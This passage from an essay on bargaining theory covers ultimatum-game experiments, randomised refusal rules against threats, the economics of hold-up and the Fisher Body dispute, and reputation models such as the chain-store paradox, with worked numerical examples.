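*On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), a summary of the experiment, reports one rejection among 24 offers at the top stake. At the stake below, about a month's income, responders rejected more than a quarter of offers. The top-stake sample is small, and few of its offers can have been close to the minimum that backward induction predicts. Still, when a year's income is at stake, people accept unequal offers that they would often reject for an hour's pay.

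### Do rejections count against causal reasoning?

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* treats the human results as a defeat for CDT, since people who refuse unfair splits get about half and the causal reasoner gets a cent. But the prediction of a cent assumes both that players follow CDT and that they are selfish. Van Damme, in his part of the joint article, stresses that game theory does not require players to be selfish. A responder who minds unfairness can follow CDT and still reject a low offer.

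For example, suppose each dollar by which the proposer's share exceeds the responder's bothers the responder as much as losing 50 cents. An offer of x out of 10 leaves a gap of 10 − 2x, so for offers up to half, accepting is worth

x − 0.5 × (10 − 2x) = 2x − 5

The responder's utility from accepting is negative when the offer x is below 2.50 dollars. It therefore rejects an offer of 2 dollars because accepting would make it worse off by its own standards, and a proposer who knows this has to offer just over 2.50. The preference works like a commitment device, much as anger can make a threat credible even when carrying it out would hurt the person who made it.

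People's objections also depend on how a split came about. Van Damme notes that a responder is more likely to accept 1 dollar out of 10 if chance produced the split or the rules forced the proposer to offer it. This could mean responders resent being exploited. This pattern also resembles a policy of refusing only when refusal gives proposers a reason to behave better.

The high-stakes results fit the first explanation better. If responders rejected 20% offers to discourage them, they would have as much reason to do so for 20,000 rupees as for 20, because the proposer's incentives grow in the same proportion. If instead they dislike unfairness only up to a point, enough money will outweigh the dislike. A 1993 model by the economist Matthew Rabin predicts this pattern, and Andersen and colleagues found it. People who reject low offers are therefore probably not following anything like FDT.

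The experiments do show that a reputation for refusing low offers raises a player's payoff, but they leave open how an agent that cares only about its own payoff should set its minimum. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* suggests choosing a policy for both roles, assuming that the other player chooses similarly. Two players who both offer and accept 50 out of 100 always reach a deal, but they get nothing if they both insist on 99.99.

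This argument alone doesn't show that the split should be equal. If everyone offered 2 dollars out of 10 and accepted 2 or more, a player who proposed half the time would average (8 + 2)/2 = 5, the same as with equal splits. Half is attractive mainly because each player expects the other to think of it.

### Accepting unfair offers only sometimes

A strict minimum of 5 dollars gives the proposer a reason to offer 5, but the responder gets nothing whenever the proposer offers less, even by honest mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky favours a gentler rule, in which the responder randomly accepts some unfair offers, but rarely enough that the proposer expects to gain less from an unfair offer than it would from a fair one.

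Suppose the responder considers 5 dollars each to be fair and the proposer demands 6. The responder accepts with probability just under 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5, so it would have done better to ask for 5. For any demand D above 5, the highest safe probability is just under 5/D. A reader of *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* gives the same condition in terms of the share offered. At these limits, the average payoffs in dollars are:

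| Proposer demands | Responder accepts just under | Proposer expects just under | Responder expects about | Average amount lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | always accepts | exactly 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71.4% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

In practice the responder would set its acceptance probability a little further below the limit for larger demands, so that demanding more always earns the proposer less. It might accept a demand of 6 with probability 82% and a demand of 9 with probability 54%. The proposer's expected payoff would then be 4.92 from the first demand and 4.86 from the second, and the responder's would be 3.28 and 0.54. With a strict minimum, the responder would have got nothing in either case.

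This works even if the proposer is an ordinary causal reasoner. It only needs to know the responder's rule before making its demand and to prefer more money to less. Committing in advance to demand 6 doesn't help the proposer, because the responder accepts with the same probability whether or not the proposer can still change its mind.

### The same rule for threats

With threats, the fair outcome is usually that nobody makes one. In the running example, a committed threat pays only if the target yields more than a third of the time, so a target that follows the rule yields with probability just under one third. At 30%, the threatener expects

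0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1

and does better to leave the target alone. If it makes the threat anyway, the target loses 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76 on average. Always refusing would cost it 100 and always yielding 20. Randomising thus saves the target about a quarter of the cost of refusal, a much smaller benefit than in the ultimatum game.

How often the target can yield depends on how much the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat. If that loss is c and the demand is d, the target must yield with probability below c/(c + d) to keep the threat from being profitable on average. For a demand of 20, the limit is 33% if the threatener would lose 10 and 83% if it would lose 100. If the threatener would lose nothing, the target must always refuse.

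In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, a driver who throws out the steering wheel gains 1 if the other driver swerves and loses 10 if they crash. The other driver can therefore make the tactic unprofitable by swerving just under 10/11 of the time (about 91%). The driver who does this loses about 1.8 on average, compared with 1 for always swerving and 10 for never swerving.

A threatener can weaken this defence by committing to punish only some refusals, as Schelling recommended. If it punishes one refusal in four, its expected loss from a refusal falls from 10 to 2.5, and the target can yield at most 2.5/22.5, or about 11%, of the time. To calculate this limit, the target has to know how much the threatener would lose by punishing a refusal and how likely it is to do so. A target that doesn't know these things can refuse every time, or yield so rarely that the threatener would not expect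 to gain on any plausible estimate.

### Weaknesses of the rule

The rule needs a prior view of what is fair, and it works just as well when that view is unreasonable. A responder who thinks it deserves 8 dollars out of 10 could accept any demand D above 2 with probability just under 2/D. The proposer would then do best to ask for only 2, since even a demand for half would be accepted less than 40% of the time. Another comment on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* makes this point and compares choosing such a rule to defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Human behaviour is only a limited guide to what is fair. According to CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, responders in Papua New Guinea commonly rejected offers of more than half, either because they disliked inequality even in their own favour or because a large gift would put them in debt to the giver.

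Two parties may also honestly disagree about what counts as a threat, for example whether a demand for 20 is extortion or debt collection.

The rule destroys value when views of fairness differ. Suppose a proposer sincerely believes that its fair share is 7 dollars, and the responder believes that it is 5. If the proposer asks for 7, the deal fails about 29% of the time, and together they lose an average of 2.86 dollars. A proposer that knew the responder's view would earn slightly more by asking for 5, so the losses come from misjudging the other side or from holding out on principle. A strict minimum would cause larger losses because every such deal would fail.

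The same loss occurs when the proposer can't respond to incentives. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* drew the objection that some proposers might be simple machines that always offer 5%. In the ten-dollar game, a responder following the rule would accept 50 cents from such a machine just under 53% of the time and average about 26 cents, when always accepting would earn it 50. Supporters of the rule would treat the machine like any other proposer, because making an exception would give people a reason to build such machines.

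A causal reasoner that has already received the offer will not follow the rule. If the offer is 1 dollar, accepting with probability p has an expected value of p dollars, so the reasoner does best by always accepting. In the running example, a target that yields with probability r has an expected loss of 20r + 100(1 − r) = 100 − 80r, which is lowest when it always yields.

Before the proposer has settled on an offer, a causal reasoner would pay for a device that made it follow the rule, since this would raise its expected share from 1 cent to $5. But it would pay more for one that made it hold out for $9.99. It has no reason to choose the fair version unless it expects the proposer to resist a higher demand.

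## What does the hold-up problem in economics show?

In the ultimatum game, the responder has spent nothing before the offer arrives. Economists also study a harsher case, called the hold-up problem, in which one party must first spend its own money to create the sum that the two will divide. This investment is worth much less outside the relationship, and once it is made, the other party bargains over the proceeds or reopens terms they had already agreed on.

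### A project worth 40 that nobody starts

Suppose an investor can spend 60 to make something worth 100 to one partner and nothing to anyone else, for a net gain of 40. If the two have not fixed a price beforehand, they bargain after the investor has spent the 60. Both get nothing if they fail to agree, so they might well split the 100 evenly, which would leave the investor with a loss of 10. The investor foresees this and doesn't invest, although a split of 80 to 20 would have left each side 20 ahead.

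The investor loses money because it has already spent the 60 before the split. Nobody has made a threat, and the split looks fair. But if the investor follows CDT, it treats the 60 as gone whatever it does next, so it accepts 50 rather than get nothing.

The investor does worse if the partner can commit to a take-it-or-leave-it demand. The partner then offers 1 and keeps 99, and the investor accepts because losing 59 is better than losing 60.

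The danger shrinks if the product has other uses. If the investor could sell it elsewhere for s, an even split of the extra gain from dealing with the partner would give it

s + (100 − s)/2 = 50 + s/2

which covers the cost of 60 once s reaches 20.

### The theory

In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of a printing press. Its owner installs it for a publisher at a rent of 5,500 dollars a day, which just covers fixed costs of 4,000 and running costs of 1,500. The next-best customer would pay 3,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can cut the rent to just above 3,500 without losing the press. They call the 2,000 difference between the two customers' rents an appropriable quasi-rent. If the publisher can convincingly announce that it will pay no more than 4,000, the owner's best option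 is to accept, since the other customer would pay 500 a day less.

The publisher is vulnerable too, because a newspaper cannot quickly find another press. Klein and colleagues consider the owner's threat to remove the press credible, even if removal is illegal, because a short interruption would cost the publisher so much. That cost explains why the publisher would fear the threat, but not why the owner would carry it out. Both sides may also waste money protecting themselves, for instance by keeping standby equipment or buying less specialised machines.

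Oliver Williamson made related arguments in the 1970s. According to Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), Williamson was mostly concerned with bargaining that goes wrong after the investment, and with how common ownership might reduce the resulting waste. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, assumed instead that the later bargaining always succeeds. In their model, all of the loss comes from poor investment decisions beforehand.

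Two managers sign a contract, and each then makes an investment that no contract can specify. When a decision later comes up that the contract does not cover, the owner of the asset involved has the right to make it, which Grossman and Hart call a residual right of control. The managers can still renegotiate, and they split the gains equally. Each manager's return on an investment is therefore half of what it yields if they cooperate plus half of what it would yield if the talks failed. In the example above, that is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. The investor gets only half the return because the investment would yield nothing if the talks failed, even though they never do.

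Hart illustrates the model with a power plant next to a coal mine. Their contract can't list every impurity that might matter over the coming decades. If ash turns out to be the problem, the mine can deliver high-ash coal without breaking the contract and charge a high price for cleaner coal. The plant's owners foresee this kind of problem, so they may build equally far from several mines and pay more for transport. Or they can buy the mine and order its manager to dig cleaner coal. But the manager, now an employee, has less reason to look for better ways to run the mine, since the new owners can take part of any gain. Buying the mine makes sense only if the plant's investment matters more than the manager's.

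### General Motors and Fisher Body

Klein and colleagues also gave the most famous real example. In 1919, General Motors (GM) agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus 17.6%. The promise encouraged Fisher to invest in equipment specialised for GM's cars, because GM could no longer threaten to buy elsewhere. It also left GM dependent on Fisher. On their account, demand soared, the price became excessive, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to GM's. GM found this intolerable and took over the firm in 1926.

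Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, rejected this story. GM had owned 60% of Fisher's shares since 1919 and bought only the remaining 40% in 1926. Fisher had built its new plants near GM's, and GM often paid for them. Three of the Fisher brothers sat on GM's executive committee by 1924, which would have been unlikely if Fisher had been extorting GM. Wasteful methods would also have hurt Fisher's business with other carmakers. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, likewise found that the two companies trusted each other.

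Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, replied that GM's 60% stake had not given it control, because until October 1924 a voting trust could act only if its four trustees, one of them a Fisher brother, all agreed. He accepted that the contract had worked well up to then and that 12 of the 14 plants Fisher added were near GM's. He argued that the trouble came when GM's output grew by 42% in 1925 and 48% in 1926, while buyers switched to closed cars. Fisher kept making Buick bodies in Detroit, 57 miles from the Buick factory in Flint, and added its 17.6% markup to the extra labour and transport costs.

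But Fisher had other reasons to stay in Detroit. It had other customers there, and a plant in Flint would have been exposed to hold-up by GM when the contract ended in 1929. Klein acknowledges both points, so what he describes as a hold-up by Fisher may partly have been a precaution against one by GM. In a later paper, quoted in Peter Klein's *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007), he dates the hold-up to 1922, when by his earlier account the contract was working. The case is therefore poor evidence that hold-up causes mergers. The surveys that Klein cites are better evidence, because they cover many studies linking specialised investment to common ownership in other industries.

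### Remedies

Coase believed that contracts and the prospect of future business usually prevent hold-up. When he toured American firms as a student in 1931–32, businessmen told him that a customer might buy the specialised equipment, even if it stood in the supplier's factory. In the worked example, the partner would pay the 60 and the investor would have no money at risk. Coase also visited A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee firm that made car frames and whose main customer was GM. Much of its equipment suited only GM's cars, yet the two firms worked together harmoniously for decades.

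An option contract can also solve the hold-up problem in the worked example. Before the investment, the partner gives the investor the right to sell the finished product to the partner for 80. If the partner later offers 50, the investor insists on 80 and makes a profit of 20.

This requires a court that can cheaply tell whether the investor delivered what it promised. If suing would cost the investor 25, it would settle for 56, which is less than it spent. Klein and colleagues mention that Westinghouse cancelled its contracts to supply uranium and that the courts had still not ruled nearly three years later. Customers that settled accepted substantially less than the contracts had promised them. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, add that the parties can always agree to replace the original contract, which severely restricts how it can provide for later changes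 in price.

Hart also considers a contract that sets no terms for the coal and only gives the power plant the right to make a final offer. The mine then accepts a price just above its costs, for the same reason that a causal reasoner accepts a cent in the ultimatum game. The plant keeps the whole gain from its investment, but it also takes any savings the mine's manager finds, so the manager has no reason to look for them.

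Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole designed a procedure that avoids this by making the manager reveal the mine's true costs, so that a contract can reward savings. Suppose coal costs 20 a tonne to dig and the manager reports 30. The plant may challenge the report by naming 20. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and receives an offer of 25 a tonne. A manager whose costs were 30 would refuse, so accepting reveals the lie, and the plant collects the fine. If the manager refuses, the plant pays a fine instead of collecting one. A manager who reasons this through reports 20 from the start. Hart knew of no contract that used such a procedure, and took this as a sign that the parties to real contracts are not fully rational.

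If the parties expect to deal with each other again, the stronger side may hold back to keep the other's business. Klein and colleagues note that this restraint lasts only if future profits exceed the gain from cheating, and that in theory it breaks down if both sides know which deal will be the last.

### Promises and threats in an experiment

Bruttel and Eisenkopf (2017) point out that people in experiments invest more than reputation and similar mechanisms can explain, and that social preferences play a major role. Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004), in *Promises, Threats and Fairness*, tested this with the same numbers as the example above. Students in Stockholm played once, in anonymous pairs. One student could invest 60 kronor, about 8 dollars at the time, to create 100. The other then proposed how to split the 100, and if the investor rejected the split, neither got any of it. If both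 cared only about money, the investor would expect to lose at least 59 kronor and would not invest.

In some pairs, the investor could send a written message along with the decision to invest. In others, the partner could send one beforehand.

| | No messages | Investor writes | Partner writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 40 | 33 | 30 |
| Investors who invested | 35% | 64% | 53% |
| Average offer to the investor | 48.57 | 63.33 | 70.00 |
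| Investor's average profit | −12.86 | −6.43 | +8.75 |

Even without messages, the most common offer was 80, which splits the net gain equally. Investors still lost money on average unless the partner could write. Of the partners whose investors went ahead, ten had made explicit promises, and all ten kept them. Nine investors threatened to reject any offer below a stated amount. Five of their partners offered less anyway, and only one of those five investors rejected the offer. One investor who had threatened to refuse anything under 80 accepted 30.

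The samples are small, and only the difference in investment between 35% and 64% is statistically significant. Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Is There a Hold‐up Problem?* (2004) reports a similar result for a game in which both sides make demands after the investment. Few people invested without messages, and investors did at least as well when their partner wrote the message as when they wrote it themselves.

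A dislike of unfairness protects an investor less than it protects a responder in the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects an unequal offer leaves both players equal, with nothing. In the hold-up problem, rejecting an offer of 50 leaves the investor at −60 and the partner at 0, while accepting it leaves them at −10 and 50. The gap is 60 either way, so an investor who rejects the offer gives up 50 kronor without making the outcome any fairer.

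In the model that Ellingsen and Johannesson use, an investor who minds each krona of disadvantage as much as losing α kronor accepts any offer of at least

100α/(1 + 2α)

With α at 0.5, the minimum is 25, the same share as in the ultimatum game with that preference. Even for very large α, it stays below the 60 the investor needs to break even, because it never reaches 50. A preference that secures a decent share in the ultimatum game therefore still leaves the investor with a loss. The same dislike of inequality makes a partner's promise of a fair split more believable, because it makes taking more less appealing.

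### How hold-up differs from a threat

A causal reasoner can be exploited in both situations because it treats what has already happened as fixed. If an investor could commit beforehand to the randomising rule for unfair offers, it would accept an unfair demand of D with probability just under 20/D, and the partner would do best to demand 20.

The losses take different forms, though. In the running example, the threatener gains the 20 that the target hands over. An investor that foresees hold-up keeps its 60 and the project never starts, so the partner gains nothing either. An outsider would see no payment or dispute, and might not realise that anyone had lost anything.

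Irreversible acts also have opposite effects in the two theories. Such an act strengthens a bargainer only if it makes poor terms less attractive than walking away. Schelling's house buyer achieved this by placing a bet that made a high price worse for him than no deal. An investor's spending instead makes having no deal worse. Before spending the 60, the investor would refuse any price below 60, but afterwards the investor will accept 1.

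A threatener gains from its target's readiness to yield and wants to keep that advantage. The partner in a hold-up would rather give up its advantage over the investor, because it gets 20 if the investor can rely on a price of 80 and nothing if the investor stays away. A partner that follows CDT would therefore sign an enforceable contract before the investment, but would break an unenforceable promise afterwards if it lost nothing by doing so. Two selfish causal reasoners can share the gain of 40 if someone will enforce the price, but in a single deal without enforcement they get none of it.

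## Can reputation replace a disposition to refuse?

A causal reasoner treats the past as settled but considers how its choices affect the future. If refusing a demand today makes later threats less likely, CDT counts that benefit in favor of refusing. A causal reasoner may therefore refuse a demand in order to protect its reputation, without any change to its decision rule.

### When refusal pays for itself

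Suppose the running example repeats. Each period, a new threatener demands 20 and has bound itself to inflict a loss of 100 if the target refuses. Suppose also that one refusal keeps all later threateners away, while a target that yields keeps facing the same demand. A target that refuses then loses 80 more today than one that yields, but saves 20 in each later period.

The discount factor, δ, is the present value of one unit received a period from now. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is low if the agent is impatient or if there may be no next period. The later savings are worth 20δ + 20δ² + 20δ³ and so on, which adds up to 20δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is worthwhile when

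20δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 80

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.8. With δ at 0.9 the savings are worth 180, and with δ at 0.7 only about 47.

For a demand d and damage h, the condition is δ ≥ 1 − d/h. If threateners need to see k refusals in a row before they stay away, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − d/h. Requiring three refusals raises the threshold for δ in the example from 0.8 to about 0.93.

Reputation works more easily in the ultimatum game, where refusing costs less. A responder who rejects 1 dollar out of 10 loses 1 dollar. If the rejection raises all later offers to 5 dollars, the responder gains 4 dollars each time, so rejecting is worthwhile once δ reaches 0.2. In *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000), Martin Nowak, Karen Page and Karl Sigmund studied a similar effect using a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. Fair offers evolved when proposers could find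 out which deals a responder had previously accepted.

But threateners can build reputations too. If a threatener that cannot bind itself expects to make the same demand every period, it loses 10 by punishing one refusal but may gain 20 in each later period. Punishing is worthwhile once δ reaches one third, far below the 0.8 the target needs. Repetition can therefore make threats credible between two causal reasoners whose threats would not be credible in a single meeting.

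Which side benefits from reputation depends partly on who has more at stake in other dealings. Schelling observes that an insurance company can threaten to sue after a car accident more convincingly than a private citizen can, because the company has to maintain its reputation for later accidents. Likewise, a union that deals with many plants can stake its reputation on a wage, while a firm with one plant and one union cannot.

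The other side must also understand what the reputation is for. Myerson illustrates this with the Athenian attack on the island of Melos. The Athenians believed that other islands would revolt if Athens spared Melos. The Melians argued that Athens had a reputation only for subjugating islands settled by Ionians, and they were Dorians. Either reputation could have sustained itself, but the two sides disagreed about which one Athens had, and Athens destroyed Melos. A target that wants a reputation for refusing threats has the same problem if others cannot tell which demands it regards as threats.

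### The chain-store paradox

So far we have assumed that later threateners learn from a refusal. The economist Reinhard Selten showed in 1978 that fully rational threateners might have no reason to. In his example, a chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn a rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. The chain would most like to have no rival, but a price war hurts both sides. Entering corresponds to making a threat, sharing to yielding, and starting a price war to refusing.

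Suppose there are 20 towns. In the last one, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival foresees this and enters. In the 19th town, a price war cannot change what will happen in the 20th, so the chain shares there too. The same argument applies to the 18th town, and so on back to the first. Likewise, a target in the running example that knows it will face exactly 20 threats yields to all of them and loses 400. If a single refusal could have ended the threats, the target would have lost 100.

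In the lecture slides *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) asks what the 101st of 1,000 rivals should do if the chain has fought the first 100. By backward induction, it should still enter, although the theory's prediction has just failed 100 times. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace this to the assumption of common knowledge, under which every firm knows that the chain prefers sharing to fighting, knows that the others know it, and so on. Under this assumption, rivals can learn nothing about the chain's future conduct from its past conduct.

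Removing the last town only partly helps. Milgrom and Roberts show that an endless series with a patient enough chain has one equilibrium in which the chain would fight any entry and nobody enters, and another in which every rival enters and the chain never fights, whatever has happened before. Patience thus makes a reputation for refusing possible, but does not guarantee that threateners will respond to it.

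### How a small doubt restores deterrence

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) changes one assumption by having the chain's rivals think there is a small chance that it enjoys price wars. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight, because fighting makes it look like a chain that enjoys them, while sharing the market once proves that it does not.

Suppose a rival does best to enter unless it thinks the probability of a price war is above 1/2. The last rival then stays out only if it thinks the probability that the chain enjoys fighting is above 1/2. For the rival before it, a probability above 1/4 is enough, and for the one before that, 1/8. This threshold halves with each step back because a rival willing to enter must expect the chain to share the market at least half the time, so if the chain fights instead, the estimated chance that it enjoys fighting at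 least doubles. If that chance starts at one in 1,000, nine doublings take it past 1/2. With more than ten towns left, even an ordinary chain would therefore fight, and rivals stay out.

Kreps and Wilson find that patience still matters. An ordinary chain gives in to the first rival if its discount factor is below 1/(1 + a), where a is the gain from having no rival divided by the cost of a fight. In the running example a is 20/80, so the threshold is again 0.8.

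The same counting shows how long a target might have to hold out. In the running example, a threat is worth making only if the chance of refusal is below 2/3. Each refusal therefore multiplies the estimated probability that the target is a committed refuser by at least 1.5. If that probability starts at one in 1,000, it can grow this way at most 17 times, because an 18th increase would take it above 1. A target that always refuses will face no more than 17 threats, provided that each threatener knows of all the earlier refusals.

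Applying the formula for k refusals gives the discount factor at which always refusing is better than always yielding, even if all the threats come at the start:

| Initial chance that the target is a committed refuser | Most threats a target that always refuses can face | Sufficient discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.956 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 0.980 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 0.987 |
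| 1 in 1,000,000 | 34 | 0.993 |

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a general result of this kind. Suppose a long-lived player meets a series of opponents, who give some positive probability, however small, to the player always following the strategy to which that player would most like to commit. Then in every Nash equilibrium the player's payoff exceeds a bound that approaches the payoff from commitment as the discount factor approaches 1.

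Wolitzky points out that opponents only have to expect the player to act as a committed player would, even if they are not convinced that it is committed. A patient causal reasoner facing threats can therefore do almost as well as a genuine refuser by behaving like one. It benefits from the existence of genuine refusers, whether they refuse out of anger or because they follow FDT, since without them nobody would have reason to suspect that it was one.

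If everyone knows for certain that the target is an ordinary causal reasoner, as rivals might if it were an AI system whose code they could read, the initial probability is zero and Selten's argument applies again, provided each threatener is also sure of what the others know. Milgrom and Roberts give an example in which an incumbent firm faces two rivals in turn. A price war costs the firm 0.2, and keeping the second rival out is worth 1. The firm thinks there is a 50% chance that the second rival knows it is not a predator and a 50% chance that this rival is unsure. Fighting the first rival would keep an unsure second rival out, so it is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. The first rival knows that the firm is not a predator, but stays out because it expects a fight anyway.

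### When both sides have a name to protect

These results assume that each opponent comes only once. A threatener who keeps returning to the same target has its own reputation to consider. Kreps and Wilson also analyse a chain facing a single rival who can enter repeatedly and who might be the sort that always enters. The result resembles Chicken, because in each round both sides are very likely to hold out but have a small chance of giving up. Holding out lowers a side's payoff now, but giving up means losing for the rest of the game.

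In *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), Abreu and Gul apply the idea to two bargainers dividing a sum. Each has a small chance of being an obstinate type that insists on a fixed share, and an ordinary bargainer can imitate such a type. Once they have made incompatible demands, each waits for the other to concede.

Suppose two bargainers are dividing 10 dollars, each demands 6, and each discounts the future at 10% a month. A bargainer gets 4 dollars if it concedes now and 6 if the other concedes. Waiting a month costs it about 10% of 4 dollars, or 40 cents. It will wait only if the other concedes often enough to make up for this, and since the other's concession is worth an extra 2 dollars, the rate has to be 0.4/2, or 20% a month. If each is obstinate with probability 1%, the standoff can last up to 23 months, after which each is certain that the other is obstinate. An ordinary bargainer expects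 no more than the 4 dollars it would get by conceding at once, so delay wastes about 2 of the 10 dollars.

In the full model, bargainers choose which obstinate type to imitate, and a greedier demand puts them in a weaker position. Abreu and Gul show that as the chance of real obstinacy approaches zero, the delay disappears. If there are enough types to choose from, the more patient bargainer gets the larger share. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, ran laboratory experiments based on this model and found that people imitated the obstinate types the experimenters had introduced.

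The guarantee for patient players can also fail when the opponent is equally patient. Wolitzky describes a game in which two players each get 1 if both choose the same particular action and 0 otherwise. Each might be committed to that action, and both would gain from expecting it. Yet in some equilibria, patient players get almost nothing. So a target that would be sure to deter a series of strangers still cannot count on outlasting one persistent threatener.

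### Price wars, kidnapping and ransomware

Reputation models fit several episodes in business. Milgrom and Roberts mention that British and American government studies found many cases of shipping lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new competitors. They also suggest that fierce price wars with Maxwell House may have persuaded Procter & Gamble not to bring its Folgers coffee to New York City. But they acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether shipping lines cut prices to deter later entrants. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because rivals who expect a price war stay away.

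Policies of never paying ransom also rely on reputation. A government that refuses to buy back a hostage accepts a terrible loss, hoping that kidnappers will stop taking its citizens. Schelling suggests a law, which he admits may be impractical, to confine all of a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, so that the kidnappers have nobody to send their demand to. Unlike a reputation, such a law would work without anyone first having to refuse a demand.

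Ransomware is software that criminals use to lock an organisation's files until it pays. Its victims have a weaker incentive to refuse than the target in the running example, because most of the benefit of refusing goes to others. Ignoring discounting, a refusal that costs the target an extra 80 recovers that cost if it prevents four later demands of 20. But suppose 1,000 organisations are equally likely to be the next victim and the attackers cannot tell which of them would pay. A refusal would then have to prevent 4,000 attacks for the refuser to expect to avoid four. Each victim does better by paying, although all of them would be better off if attackers expected every victim to refuse.

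A ban on payments can correct this in the same way as the bet that Schelling's house buyer makes. A victim that would lose 100 by refusing and 20 by paying will refuse if the expected penalty for paying exceeds 80. If the authorities detect only a quarter of payments, the fine has to exceed 320. At the same detection rate, the fine has to exceed 3,920 for a hospital that would lose 1,000 by refusing a demand for 20. A moderate fine therefore stops payments by victims with little to lose, but it gives attackers a reason to target those with more to lose and gives victims who pay a reason to hide the attack.

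Simple comparisons between countries cannot show how well a policy of refusing to pay ransoms works. Suppose kidnappers take 100 citizens from each of two countries every year, and one country stops paying. If 30 kidnappings shift from that country to the other, the refusing country has 70 and its neighbour has 130, but the total is still 200. Comparisons are also unreliable because governments that say they never pay may pay in secret, and because some kidnappers want publicity more than money.

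The share of ransomware victims who pay might fall because more of them refuse for strategic reasons, or equally because more organisations keep good backups, which reduce the damage from refusing. In the running example, a target whose loss falls from 100 to 15 refuses a demand for 20 even if it ignores its reputation. To isolate the effect of a ban on paying ransoms, a researcher would need to compare similar organisations inside and outside the ban, include attacks that victims do not report, and check whether attackers had moved to organisations that the ban does not cover.

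### Where reputation fails

A causal reasoner that expects no further threats has no reason to protect its reputation, so it yields. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is more valuable when its owner can use it more often. They suggest that people who move often may therefore have less incentive to build one. An agent that expects many small threats may refuse them all and still give in to a large one it expects to face only once.

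Suppose such a threat demands 2,000 and would cost the target 10,000 if carried out. Refusing then costs 8,000 more than yielding. If the only benefit of refusing is to prevent later demands of 20, the discount factor has to be at least 0.9975 to justify it. Below that, the causal reasoner yields, provided that yielding doesn't also invite the smaller threats. It might argue that the large demand was an exception, but whether others accept this depends on what they took its reputation to be.

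Secrecy also removes the reputational incentive to refuse, as it does for Schelling's union when nobody will learn of the settlement. A threatener can exploit this by promising to keep the payment secret. If the target believes the promise and doesn't expect the same threatener to return, paying costs only 20, while refusing costs 100 and does nothing for the target's reputation.

Partial secrecy can slowly destroy an existing reputation. Wolitzky presents a 2004 result by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson for games in which opponents see only unreliable signs of what a player has done. Once a target has a firm reputation for refusing, outsiders will dismiss an occasional sign of payment as an error, so the target gains by paying now and then. But the signs accumulate, and in the long run outsiders learn that the target is not a committed refuser. The target may still have done well, because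 a patient player's average payoff depends mostly on the period before outsiders learn this.

Finally, some threats could end the game. Suppose each future period is worth 200 to the target apart from any threats, and that punishment would destroy the target with probability x, in addition to costing it 100. Refusing then saves 20 in each later period but loses 200x on average, so it is worthwhile only if

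(20 − 200x) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 80

With a 5% chance of destruction, the threshold for δ rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. At 10%, the left side is zero, so refusal isn't worthwhile however patient the agent is.

Luo (2024), in *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit*, studies a broader class of games in which the players' actions affect the chance that play ends for good. In these games, reputation can be useless even to a very patient player whose actions everyone observes. In Luo's version of the chain-store game, the chain risks exit by giving in, because a rival that enters successfully may displace it permanently. The chain can still get the full benefit of commitment if its future is valuable enough, after allowing for the risk of exit, and if rivals with the same beliefs about it always act alike. If their behaviour can vary for reasons unrelated to those beliefs, the chain may get no more than the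 lowest payoff its rivals can hold it to.

A causal reasoner yields to a threat whose punishment would probably destroy it, no matter how much it values its reputation, unless it changed its decision rule or otherwise bound itself before the threat arrived.

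## Can a causal reasoner protect itself by changing its own decision rule?

An agent that would lose more by refusing a threat than by yielding has to prepare before the threatener commits to the threat. Schelling suggested several ways to do this. The best is to do at once whatever the threatener hopes to prevent, since no threat can deter an act that has already happened. Failing that, the target can commit itself to the act. If a police officer writes a car's licence number on a numbered, indelible ticket before speaking to the driver, the driver gains nothing by making threats. Yale protected its teachers similarly by barring them from changing a grade once they had recorded it.

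A target can also leave the decision to someone the threatener cannot reach. Some truck owners have put up signs telling robbers that the driver does not control the alarm or locks. Trade negotiators with instructions only about cheese and cars cannot decide how to respond to a threat to raise some other tariff. Schelling recommends being hard to find, since a protection racket has to find people at home to threaten them. He also recommends sharing the risk with others beforehand. In the running example, if insurance covers more than 80 of the 100, the target loses less by refusing than by paying 20. The insurer would then prefer to pay the 20 itself, so the policy must also forbid that.

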